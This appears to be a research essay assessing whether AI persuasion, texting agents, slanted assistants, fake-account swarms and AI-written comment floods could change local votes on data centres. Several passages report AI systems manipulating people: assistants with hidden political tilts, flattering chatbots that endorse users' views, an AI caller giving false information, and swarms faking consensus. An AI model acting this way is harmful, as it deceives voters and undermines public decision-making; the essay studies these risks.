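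*Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) reports a field experiment with Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates today's language models. Resistbot reminded its users to vote in a 2019 election and told them where and when to vote. Turnout rose by 1.8 percentage points. Those users had chosen to use a political chatbot, so they were probably easier to reach than most residents. A modern chatbot that helped people plan their trip to the polls might do better, but a 20-point rise would be extraordinary.

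Chatbots that only inform people have had mixed results. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot that answered questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital voter guide. The chatbot improved people's ability to answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. Macdonald (2026) describes similar experiments with nearly 2,900 young Americans who belonged to no party. A neutral chatbot raised their knowledge of the parties' positions on the issues they cared about by about 13 points, but had little effect on voting intention. By contrast, Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that users of a nonpartisan AI guide became more likely to say they intended to vote.

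Most of these results are about whether people vote. Someone who votes in every election will turn up anyway, and if a chatbot has changed their mind about a data centre, they can vote accordingly with no extra effort. The experiments on attitudes are therefore still the better guide for regular voters, while the petition experiments matter more for people who usually stay at home.

### Which side would gain in a moratorium fight?

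The side with more sympathisers has more people to mobilise. In Gallup's poll, people strongly opposed to a local data centre outnumbered those strongly in favour by nearly seven to one. If chatbots mainly mobilise people who already agree, and both sides use equally good ones, the opponents will gain more signatures, donations and votes.

That advantage disappears if only the developer mobilises, and the moratorium is most at risk when few people vote. The table uses the same invented town of 10,000 voters and adds a version in which 77% want to keep the moratorium, the same share that rejected data centres across the November 2026 measures. Both sides turn out at the same rate before the developer starts its campaign.

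| Keep–repeal split | Turnout | Votes to keep and to repeal | Extra votes needed for repeal | Repeal supporters at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 50% | 3,000 and 2,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 |
| 60–40 | 10% | 600 and 400 | 201 | 3,600 |
| 77–23 | 50% | 3,850 and 1,150 | 2,701 | 1,150 |
| 77–23 | 10% | 770 and 230 | 541 | 2,070 |

At 50% turnout, the developer in the more hostile town would lose even if all its supporters voted. At 10% turnout, it could win by getting about a quarter of the supporters who would otherwise stay home to vote. In the 60–40 town, at the same turnout, it would need only one in 18 of them, which would raise its side's turnout by about five points. But an effect as small as Resistbot's would produce just 72 extra votes, even if the chatbot reached all 4,000 supporters of repeal. If the developer did achieve a five-point rise and opponents matched it, they would gain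 300 votes to the developer's 200.

A developer or a friendly council might therefore prefer a special election to a question on a busy November ballot. The New Republic lists further data-centre votes in Arkansas and North Dakota in December 2026. However, low turnout favours whichever side cares more, and opponents of data centres seem to care a great deal. Mother Jones quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, saying that people he canvassed almost always brought up utility bills and data centres unprompted. It also reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the November measures. People this motivated may vote without a chatbot's encouragement, so AI may do less to raise turnout on their side.

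Council hearings involve even fewer people. If thirty residents normally attend, twenty more can change the council's impression of what the town wants. No experiment has tested whether a chatbot can get people to spend an evening at a hearing, and the clicking task gives reason to doubt that it could. Opponents in places such as Upper Sandusky have already got people to attend without AI. Developers have fewer sympathisers, but some, such as construction workers who hope for jobs, have a strong personal reason to come. Developers can also pay their own staff to attend.

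A successful petition does not guarantee a successful vote. In Harwood, North Dakota, data-centre opponents needed 40 signatures to get their measure on the ballot and collected 91 in three days, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026). Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026) reports that the measure lost on 3 November by 325 votes to 105, so it received only 14 more votes than the petition had signatures.

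The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had urged voters to reject the measure, and Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that its supporters thought the campaign against them played a major role in its defeat. The lead organiser, Michael Swartz, also blamed the ballot wording, which he said would have made him vote no himself. The measure would not have affected the data centre already planned for the town, so its defeat is weak evidence of what residents thought of that project. But it shows that a minority can gather signatures quickly, and that those signatures may reveal little about what the majority thinks.

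A petition can still help a campaign after it has been filed. In *Recruitment by Petition*, Carpenter uses historical cases, including the American campaign against slavery, to argue that organisers can use a list of signatures to identify and find people who agree with them. Participants who signed in the British experiments gave the campaign groups their email addresses and agreed to further contact. A residents' group could use such a list to fill a hearing months later. A developer could do the same, but its list would probably be much shorter in most of the towns that voted in November.

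## Can persuasive AI reach enough voters outside an experiment?

Persuasive AI could probably reach enough voters to change the result only where the vote is already close. When campaigns used AI agents to text voters in 2026, only about one or two texts in a hundred led to a conversation. Researchers avoided this problem in the experiments by paying people to take part. In Sunbury, 79% voted to limit data centres. To defeat the limit, a developer would have had to talk to about three-quarters of its supporters, even with a chatbot as persuasive as those in the British experiments.

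### Exposure and persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to exposure, meaning how many people receive a message and how often. A message's total effect depends on both the size of its audience and how far it moves each person, but audience size varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A widely seen message of average persuasiveness therefore usually changes more opinion than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

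In the contest between AI and human persuaders, AI moved attitudes by 12.9 points, less than three times as far as ordinary online workers did. If a chatbot with that effect talked to 1% of a town, the town's average opinion would move by about 0.13 points. A leaflet that moved its readers by one point would move the average by 0.2 points if a fifth of the town read it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* accepts much of this argument. It grants that 14-minute conversations are hard to get outside a paid survey, and that identity checks on messaging platforms may keep AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

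The argument is weaker in a small town. A national advertiser may reach a hundred times as many people as its rival, but in a city of fewer than 9,000 people both sides can put a leaflet through every door. Once both have reached everyone, the more persuasive side has the advantage. But a chatbot's persuasiveness helps only if people agree to talk to it.

### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both the cost of reaching people and the effect on those reached. Three of the researchers later compared how persuasive seven newer models were.

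The research began with two survey experiments comparing AI chatbots with videos. In one, 5,198 Americans watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants, talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the same policy, or watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about five points of that increase remained five weeks later. In the other experiment, which covered three policies and 5,267 people, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as a newer Claude model.

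The researchers then estimated what each method would cost in a real campaign. For advertisements, they used a price of $50 per thousand YouTube views, which campaign practitioners had given them for the 2024 election. They also asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain among people who had not been told to pay attention. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces the five-point effect to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

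For chatbots, the researchers bought ads from Meta, Facebook's owner, inviting people to talk to one. In a second round, they offered $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They assumed that a chatbot would be as persuasive as it had been in the survey, persuading one voter for every 20 conversations.

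| Method | Cost of each view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect. If they kept just over 2%, they would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods. At the median expert's estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. Google's own data also suggested an advertising price of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which alone would cut the $100 per persuaded voter to between $5 and $16.

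Chen and colleagues used such a low figure because field experiments often find that campaigning has very little effect, and experts tend to overestimate how well they can predict persuasion. But the researchers acknowledge that their estimate may be too favourable to the chatbot, because people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people who came through Meta.

More persuasive chatbots would change the estimate less than these assumptions do. In the team's later experiments, a newer chatbot raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 percentage points. If that gain lasted as well as the earlier one, the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot would fall by about a third. Changing the assumption from 1% to 14% changes the cost of advertising fourteenfold.

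Cost is also a poor guide to how many people a campaign can reach. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculated that showing it to half of all American adults would produce about 57,000 votes nationwide. They considered even that optimistic, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other organisations. At the same rate, showing the advertisement to everyone in Sunbury would lead to about 80 conversations and persuade about four voters.

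Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer. Amazon planned to spend $2 billion in Sunbury, and paying every resident $100 to talk to a chatbot would cost less than $1 million. The Meta test offered only $1, so it doesn't show how many people would accept a larger sum. Paying residents $100 just before an election could look like an attempt to buy votes, which would give opponents a new argument.

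### AI texting campaigns in 2026

Campaigns tried AI phone calls before AI text messages. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) describes Ashley, an AI caller that the start-up Civox built for a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania. In a test, Ashley answered questions about the candidate's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

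By 2026 several firms were selling AI agents that text with voters. One of them, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target, according to a report by the public broadcaster NPR, carried by KERA News as *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Experts told NPR that Republicans had adopted the technology faster than Democrats. One Republican strategist thought Democrats might be more reluctant because of concerns about jobs and AI's environmental footprint.

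Convos' agent discusses only the speeches, press releases and policy positions that a campaign gives the company. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, uses another bot to check its agent's answers before sending them. CBS News reports that Convos scores each voter after a conversation, from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The campaign gets the score and can read the messages.

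A developer could use those scores even if the agent changed nobody's mind. The scores would identify the minority who favour a data centre, and the developer could then encourage them to vote or attend a hearing. The messages would also show which objections residents raise most often.

Few people reply at any length. The figures below come from the campaigns and their vendors, who benefit if the technology looks successful.

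| Campaign or firm | Messages or people texted | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin, spring 2026 | more than 1.1 million people | more than 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political, to July 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Vector Political, later in 2026 | more than 3 million texts | more than 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Ace Parsi, West Virginia | 23,000 texts | about 400 | 1.7% |

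Where a rate is measured per text sent, the share of people who talk may be somewhat higher, because one person can receive several texts. Vector's Marty Santalucia also gave NPR a higher response rate, of 5% to 10%. But he said that only 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. His figures would be consistent if the higher rate includes brief replies, such as requests to stop.

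The Wisconsin campaign was the largest single campaign in the table. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to support Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted voters it had identified as undecided. The conversations with the AI took place in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026).

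Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show the texts helped her. Even if everyone who replied had changed sides, that would be less than 1% of the people contacted. People who reply may also differ from those who don't. Some may already like the candidate and want to know where to vote, while others may want to argue.

A randomised field trial could measure these campaigns' effect by leaving a random group of voters off the list, but none of the press accounts describes one. Vote Forward, which organises volunteers to write to voters, tested its letters in Wisconsin's 2023 Supreme Court race. Its *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one type of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, while another had an effect of 0.1 points, too small to interpret. The experiment didn't measure how people voted.

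AI texts would be hard to test in this way. If only 1% of recipients talk to the agent, even a large effect on them would barely change the average for everyone contacted. Detecting a change of a tenth of a percentage point in turnout would take millions of voters. A campaign could learn more by waiting for people to reply, then randomly giving half of them an agent that talks about something else. That would show how much the agent influences people who are willing to talk, but not the 98% or 99% who aren't.

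The effect may be smaller than in the British experiments. Santalucia says Vector trained its agents in deep canvassing, which did worse in the British tests than simply telling a chatbot to be persuasive. Text conversations may also be shorter than the 14-minute exchanges in the later experiments, although Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour.

### A crowded channel

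Voters already receive many political texts. Washingtonian's *why are annoying political texts out of control* (2024) cites an estimate of 15 billion in 2022, or about 50 for every phone in the United States. One woman in Cleveland, Ohio, told NPR that she received as many as five a day and could not tell who was behind them, even when messages from an AI were presented as good information.

Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Apple and other firms can filter unwanted texts out of the main inbox, which makes campaign messages easier to ignore. If every campaign buys an AI agent, voters will get more invitations to talk but have no more time, so response rates could fall. Later campaigns may therefore get worse results than early ones.

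AI might still reach people who avoid human canvassers. Jessica Alter, who co-founded a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told CBS News that campaigns should listen to voters who would rather talk to a chatbot than to a stranger at the door. But she told NPR that AI was best used to find new ways to reach people and should not be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

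### How people judge a campaign that uses AI

People think less of a campaign that contacts them through AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to contact them. The campaign would use either a person or a chatbot, and its aim was either to inform them or to persuade them.

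The table gives the average differences on seven-point scales.

| Judgement | AI instead of a person: US | AI instead of a person: UK | Persuasion instead of information: US | Persuasion instead of information: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
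| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

*Too small to distinguish from zero.

Using AI did the most damage to the outreach's acceptability and the organisation's reputation. Trying to persuade people mainly made them feel that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat. AI didn't make people resent persuasion even more, although the researchers had expected it to. In Britain, several of the negative effects of persuasion were smaller when AI did the persuading.

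AI didn't make people less willing to take part. However, the study asked about an imagined encounter, and what people say they would do doesn't reliably predict whether they will reply. Average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, which seems high compared with a real conversation rate of 1% or 2%.

Evidence from actual conversations suggests that an AI label doesn't make a chatbot's arguments less persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. Both versions moved opinions equally far at first, and there was no clear difference between them five weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also cites research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A Convos representative told Campaigns & Elections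 that some people were more inclined to reply when they knew they were texting with an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A resident might accept a chatbot's point about water use and still think less of the company that sent it. That could matter more to a data-centre developer than to a candidate, who needs support only on election day, because the developer may have to return to the same town for zoning approval, tax incentives and later expansion. The experiments on labels didn't include a developer with a project to defend, so they can't show whether a developer's involvement would make people trust the chatbot less.

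Opponents of data centres may react more strongly than the average participant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who saw AI as risky penalised campaigns more for using it. In the United States, they were also less willing to talk to an AI than to a person. But British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to AI, which supports Alter's point about reaching people who dislike canvassers.

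### Rules on automated texts and calls

American campaigns cannot legally send automated texts to people who have not requested them (NPR, 2020). Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and that AI takes over when the voter replies. Campaigns probably do this partly to comply with the law. But CBS News describes an AI agent that sends the first message itself, so practice may vary between vendors.

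The rules on AI voices are stricter. In 2024, some New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the Democratic primary. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the incident led the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, to make AI-generated voice calls illegal. The ruling applied existing law on artificial voices, which allows such calls if the recipient has agreed to them in advance. A developer would therefore need residents' consent before having an AI phone every home in a town.

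California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to KERA News, and New Jersey was considering its own rule in July. There is no such federal requirement, Deseret News reports. It says 29 states ban or require labels on political deepfakes (AI-made images, videos or voices), but that those laws don't govern how a chatbot describes a candidate.

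Disclosure rules seem unlikely to stop an AI texting campaign. Parsi's campaign told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot, and it had the highest conversation rate in the table. Consent is a bigger obstacle, because most residents never agreed to hear from a data-centre developer.

### How many conversations would Sunbury have needed?

A simple way to estimate a chatbot's effect on a town is to multiply the share of voters it reaches by how far it moves each one, then allow for fading. If a developer's chatbot talked to 10% of Sunbury's voters, several times the rate of the texting campaigns, and moved each by 12.9 points, the average attitude across the city would shift by 1.3 points. After ten months, when 1.9 points of each voter's shift remained, the average shift would be 0.2 points.

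If only 1.7% of voters talked to the chatbot, as in Parsi's campaign, the shift would be about 0.2 points at first and 0.03 after ten months.

Talking to the same people again might help, but researchers know little about how much. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, a study of partisan articles and video clips, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that one short item could affect opinion for up to a week, but concluded that measuring the added effect of repeated exposure would require an unrealistic number of participants. They also describe one earlier study in which a second exposure added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. A second conversation with a chatbot could be different, since the chatbot can answer new objections.

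A 1.3-point shift in average attitude doesn't mean that 1.3% of voters change sides. Only supporters of Sunbury's limit who were already near the middle would switch, and the election result doesn't show how many of them there were.

The share of people who switched sides gives a more direct estimate. In the British experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. The table applies that rate to several contests, each scaled to 1,000 votes. It assumes that the conversations happen just before the vote and that turnout stays the same.

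| Contest | Votes for the restriction | Voters who must switch | Conversations needed | Share of the restriction's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | 790 | 291 | 607 | 77% |
| Grove City | 546 | 47 | 98 | 18% |
| Sprigg | 530 | 31 | 65 | 12% |
| Invented near-even contest | 510 | 11 | 23 | 4.5% |

Reaching 77% of the limit's supporters in Sunbury would require about 45 times the conversation rate of Parsi's campaign. A more persuasive chatbot could not make up for such a low rate, because even one that converted everybody it talked to would have to reach 37% of those supporters.

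The 48% also makes the task look easier than it is, because it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. The researchers reported no comparable rate for the control group, so the AI's own effect is unknown. To win in Sunbury, a developer that talked to every supporter of the limit would need the AI itself to change the answers of at least 37% of them. If 11 of the 48 percentage points came from people who would have switched anyway, even reaching every supporter might not be enough.

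The developer would have a much better chance in a near-even contest. With 51% in favour of a restriction, it would need to talk to 23 of the restriction's 510 supporters to defeat it. At Parsi's rate it would talk to about nine and convert about four, and the restriction would survive by 506 votes to 494. Texting alone could reverse a lead of about 0.8 percentage points at most. But the developer could also knock on doors, send several rounds of texts, or use the agent's scores to find its own supporters and get them to vote. Together, these might be enough in this invented contest, provided the restriction's supporters didn't do the same.

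## Could AI change decisions without campaigning voter by voter?

AI could influence some decisions about data centres without anyone contacting voters. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT already have the audience that texting campaigns lack, so a slight slant in their answers could matter more than a very persuasive chatbot that few residents talk to. Networks of fake accounts could make a minority look like a majority, but most of the AI-assisted ones exposed so far reached few real people. Mass letters to officials look more promising for a developer, at least where nobody checks who sent them.

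### Assistants that people already use

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants each week, including about politics. A resident who wonders whether a data centre would raise electricity bills may ask one. The company that runs the assistant can then reach that resident without buying an advertisement or hoping for a reply.

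People may also be less wary of an assistant than of a campaign. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one persona, cites a study in which people resisted opposing views less when a chatbot presented them. They thought the chatbot was less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human source.

An assistant's answers can lean one way because the company, or someone with access to its systems, deliberately built in the tilt through training or instructions. They can also lean by accident because of the material the model learned from.

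In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately biased chatbots on 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Each person used a version of GPT-3.5 that was either neutral or had hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative. The researchers didn't mention that the chatbot might be biased. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and when they had to form an opinion on an unfamiliar topic, four in five began by asking what it was, much as they would with a search engine.

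One of those topics was multifamily housing, which, like a data-centre dispute, concerns what may be built where. On this and another topic that liberals usually favour, the conservative chatbot reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans, compared with the neutral one.

In a second task, participants played a city mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then gave their final figures. The table shows how far the budgets moved, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of the participant's.

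| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7* | +3.0* | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4* | −6.6 | −1.8* |

*Not reliably different from the change with the neutral chatbot.

Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. The budget task suggests that a biased assistant could affect a real mayor or council member who used it to think through a decision. But the participants had no constituents to answer to and no staff to advise them. The researchers also measured the changes immediately, and they gave the chatbots strong instructions that a company might struggle to hide.

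A chatbot can also shift people's preferences more subtly, by how it frames facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three had the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour higher spending and another to favour lower spending. Those two chatbots moved people's preferences in the intended direction on average.

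Some people moved the other way when the framing clashed with their values. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, often by hardening their original view. The study was small and exploratory, and another 178 people started it but didn't finish or had technical problems. Still, people who object to data centres because they distrust large technology companies might resist AI persuasion in the same way.

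### The slant that assistants already have

Researchers have found unintended political bias in ordinary AI assistants. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries on two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. GPT-4o's readers ended up with slightly more liberal opinions of the events than Wikipedia's readers, even though nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade them. Daniel Karell, the senior author, called the effects modest but thought they could build up in people who often use chatbots to look up facts.

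Similarly, Fisher and colleagues found that on topics liberals usually favour, their neutral chatbot moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction, and their deliberately liberal chatbot moved them no further.

Assistants can also adjust their answers to the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements that revealed a user's politics, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. The answers changed with the user's apparent views. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers were closest to those it gave to people on the left.

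None of these experiments covered data centres or AI regulation, and a general left-wing slant is weak evidence of how an assistant would answer questions about them. Objections to data centres come from both parties. TheBlaze's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse* (2026), a column in a conservative outlet, describes Republican primary voters in Utah and Maryland voting out county commissioners who had backed or negotiated with data-centre developers. An assistant with a mild liberal slant might stress pollution and water use, which would help opponents of data centres.

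An assistant that adapts to its users would probably also fail to change the minds of many data-centre opponents. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed people's opinions almost 50% more often than other humans did. Users trusted those chatbots more and preferred them. A company that wanted its assistant to defend data centres would therefore have to make it disagree with many of its users, who might like it less.

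### How much could a deliberate tilt achieve?

AI companies have a reason to want more data centres, and they control how their assistants are trained. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes the British researchers' concern that powerful groups with privileged access to post-training could use it to gain more power. But none of the experiments on slant found that a company had slanted its assistant on purpose.

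The size of the audience matters. Suppose a third of a town's voters ask an assistant about a proposed data centre, and a slight tilt in its answers moves each of them by one point on a 100-point scale. The town's average opinion would move by about 0.33 points. A far more persuasive chatbot that reached voters at the best texting campaign's rate would move it by about 0.2 points.

Neither shift would have threatened a restriction as popular as Sunbury's. But a tilt could run in every town at once for months, at almost no extra cost. Small shifts in hundreds of places might decide a few close votes, or make a state legislator slightly more confident about overriding local limits.

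The main obstacle is the risk of getting caught. Researchers can put the same question to several assistants thousands of times and compare the answers, which would expose a consistent slant that no single user would notice. Personalisation makes this harder, because auditors would need test accounts that resemble residents' accounts. Employees could also reveal the plan. A company caught biasing its assistant to help its own building projects would damage the trust that makes the assistant influential, and residents could switch to a rival's.

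Switching would help less if several companies gained from the same projects. Residents would then depend more on outside auditors, local journalists and neighbours who had read the planning documents.

### Rules on manipulation by AI

AI companies' policies mostly restrict their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which connected accounts pretend to be independent, and bans users who break the rule. That policy would apply to a developer that used Claude to run fake accounts, but it wouldn't stop an AI company from changing how its own assistant answers.

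The European Union's AI Act applies to AI companies themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers only systems that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, a category with extra duties for developers.

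A slight bias in a general-purpose assistant might escape both rules. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a bias of a few points had done significant harm, and the company could say that it hadn't built the assistant to influence a vote. The Act also doesn't govern what an assistant tells an Ohio resident about a nearby data centre.

### Faking agreement with AI swarms

A campaign can influence people by changing what they think everyone else believes, without arguing with them. The policy brief *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will make this much easier.

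Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same script, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved alike. An AI swarm could run thousands of accounts with different personalities, writing styles and posting habits. The accounts could join existing communities, learn which messages get a response and stay active for years.

People often judge an issue partly by what others seem to think. If what appear to be many unconnected residents say they now support a data centre, others may conclude that most of the town agrees, even though one sponsor controls them all. Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus. It might persuade some people and discourage others from speaking up.

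The brief offers little evidence that this works, and acknowledges that field experiments on online influence find modest changes in attitude, if any. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter, and 1% of users saw 70% of what it posted. Researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the weak results to reliance on human labour, crude messages and slow adaptation. AI could improve on all three, but better messages might not reach more people.

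### How far have real operations reached?

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes nine influence operations that used Claude. The company rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays within a single community on a single platform) to six. The table lists six of the nine.

| Operation | What it produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister for stopping an electricity price rise | Batches of 50 posts | One |
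| Network traced to a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Political platform aimed at Malaysia, linked to a Turkish firm | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Fake news favouring an opposition party in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
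| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts and online posts | Four |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The French network published in about 20 languages, but there was no evidence its stories spread beyond its own sites and accounts. The operations with the widest reach used state media that already had an audience. AI made propaganda cheap to produce but didn't supply the audience, a problem texting campaigns also have.

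The Kenyan operation is the closest to a data-centre dispute because it concerned electricity prices and imitated spontaneous public feeling. The person behind it used the same method to advertise retail brands. Anthropic concluded that the posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers and did not reach or influence any real people.

These results offer limited reassurance. Anthropic often closes accounts while an operation is just starting, so some operations never had a chance to find an audience. It also sees only the operations that use Claude and that its staff detect. A successful swarm might run on an open model and escape notice. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) wrote in January that he knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified large influence operations relying heavily on AI.

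OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also suggests that AI usually supports older methods. It reports that the people behind such operations typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

### Fake accounts in the data-centre debate

Covert accounts have already appeared in arguments about data centres. Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate* that OpenAI found suspected Chinese activity on the subject. On the other side, Jackson and Totoni (2026) describe in *Big Tech’s PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* journalists' allegations about groups that campaign for the AI industry. One group allegedly runs several fake accounts on X. Another seems to get much of its engagement from fake accounts, and a third may have ties to a news site that appears to be AI-generated. The journalists'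 findings don't show how many residents saw this activity or changed their minds.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that people will mistake genuine users for bots and use false accusations to discredit them. Something similar happened in Box Elder County, Utah, where hundreds of people protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

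A swarm would face particular difficulties in a small town, where an account that claims to belong to a resident invites questions about which street they live on and whom they know. Fake accounts also can't vote, so the consensus they fake can affect a ballot measure only by changing real people's behaviour. A swarm might do more in a state capital, where legislators can't know most of the people who claim to live in their districts.

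### Flooding officials with comments

Misleading a few officials about public opinion may be easier than changing that opinion. Officials without a recent poll have to judge what people want partly from emails, formal comments and hearings.

The best-known AI-related case comes from Southern California. In 2025 the region's air-quality agency considered a rule to phase out gas-powered water heaters and furnaces by gradually raising their cost with small surcharges. More than 20,000 comments arrived through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises AI-written messages. The agency's board then rejected the rule by 7 votes to 5. Wilkins describes the case in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, drawing on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation.

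Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the comments could have been decisive. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said that CiviClick had made the "ultimate difference", and agency staff told the newspaper that the comments had influenced the board. But Klink made his claim in a sponsored interview, and the gas industry had also been fighting the agency in court. At least three people said they hadn't known that comments had been sent in their names. It is also unclear whether or where the campaign used AI.

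People can produce fake comments in bulk without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of them, supporting repeal, and a single college student submitted more than 7 million opposing it. The commission repealed the rules, as its chairman had planned before the comments came in, so the fake comments probably didn't change the outcome.

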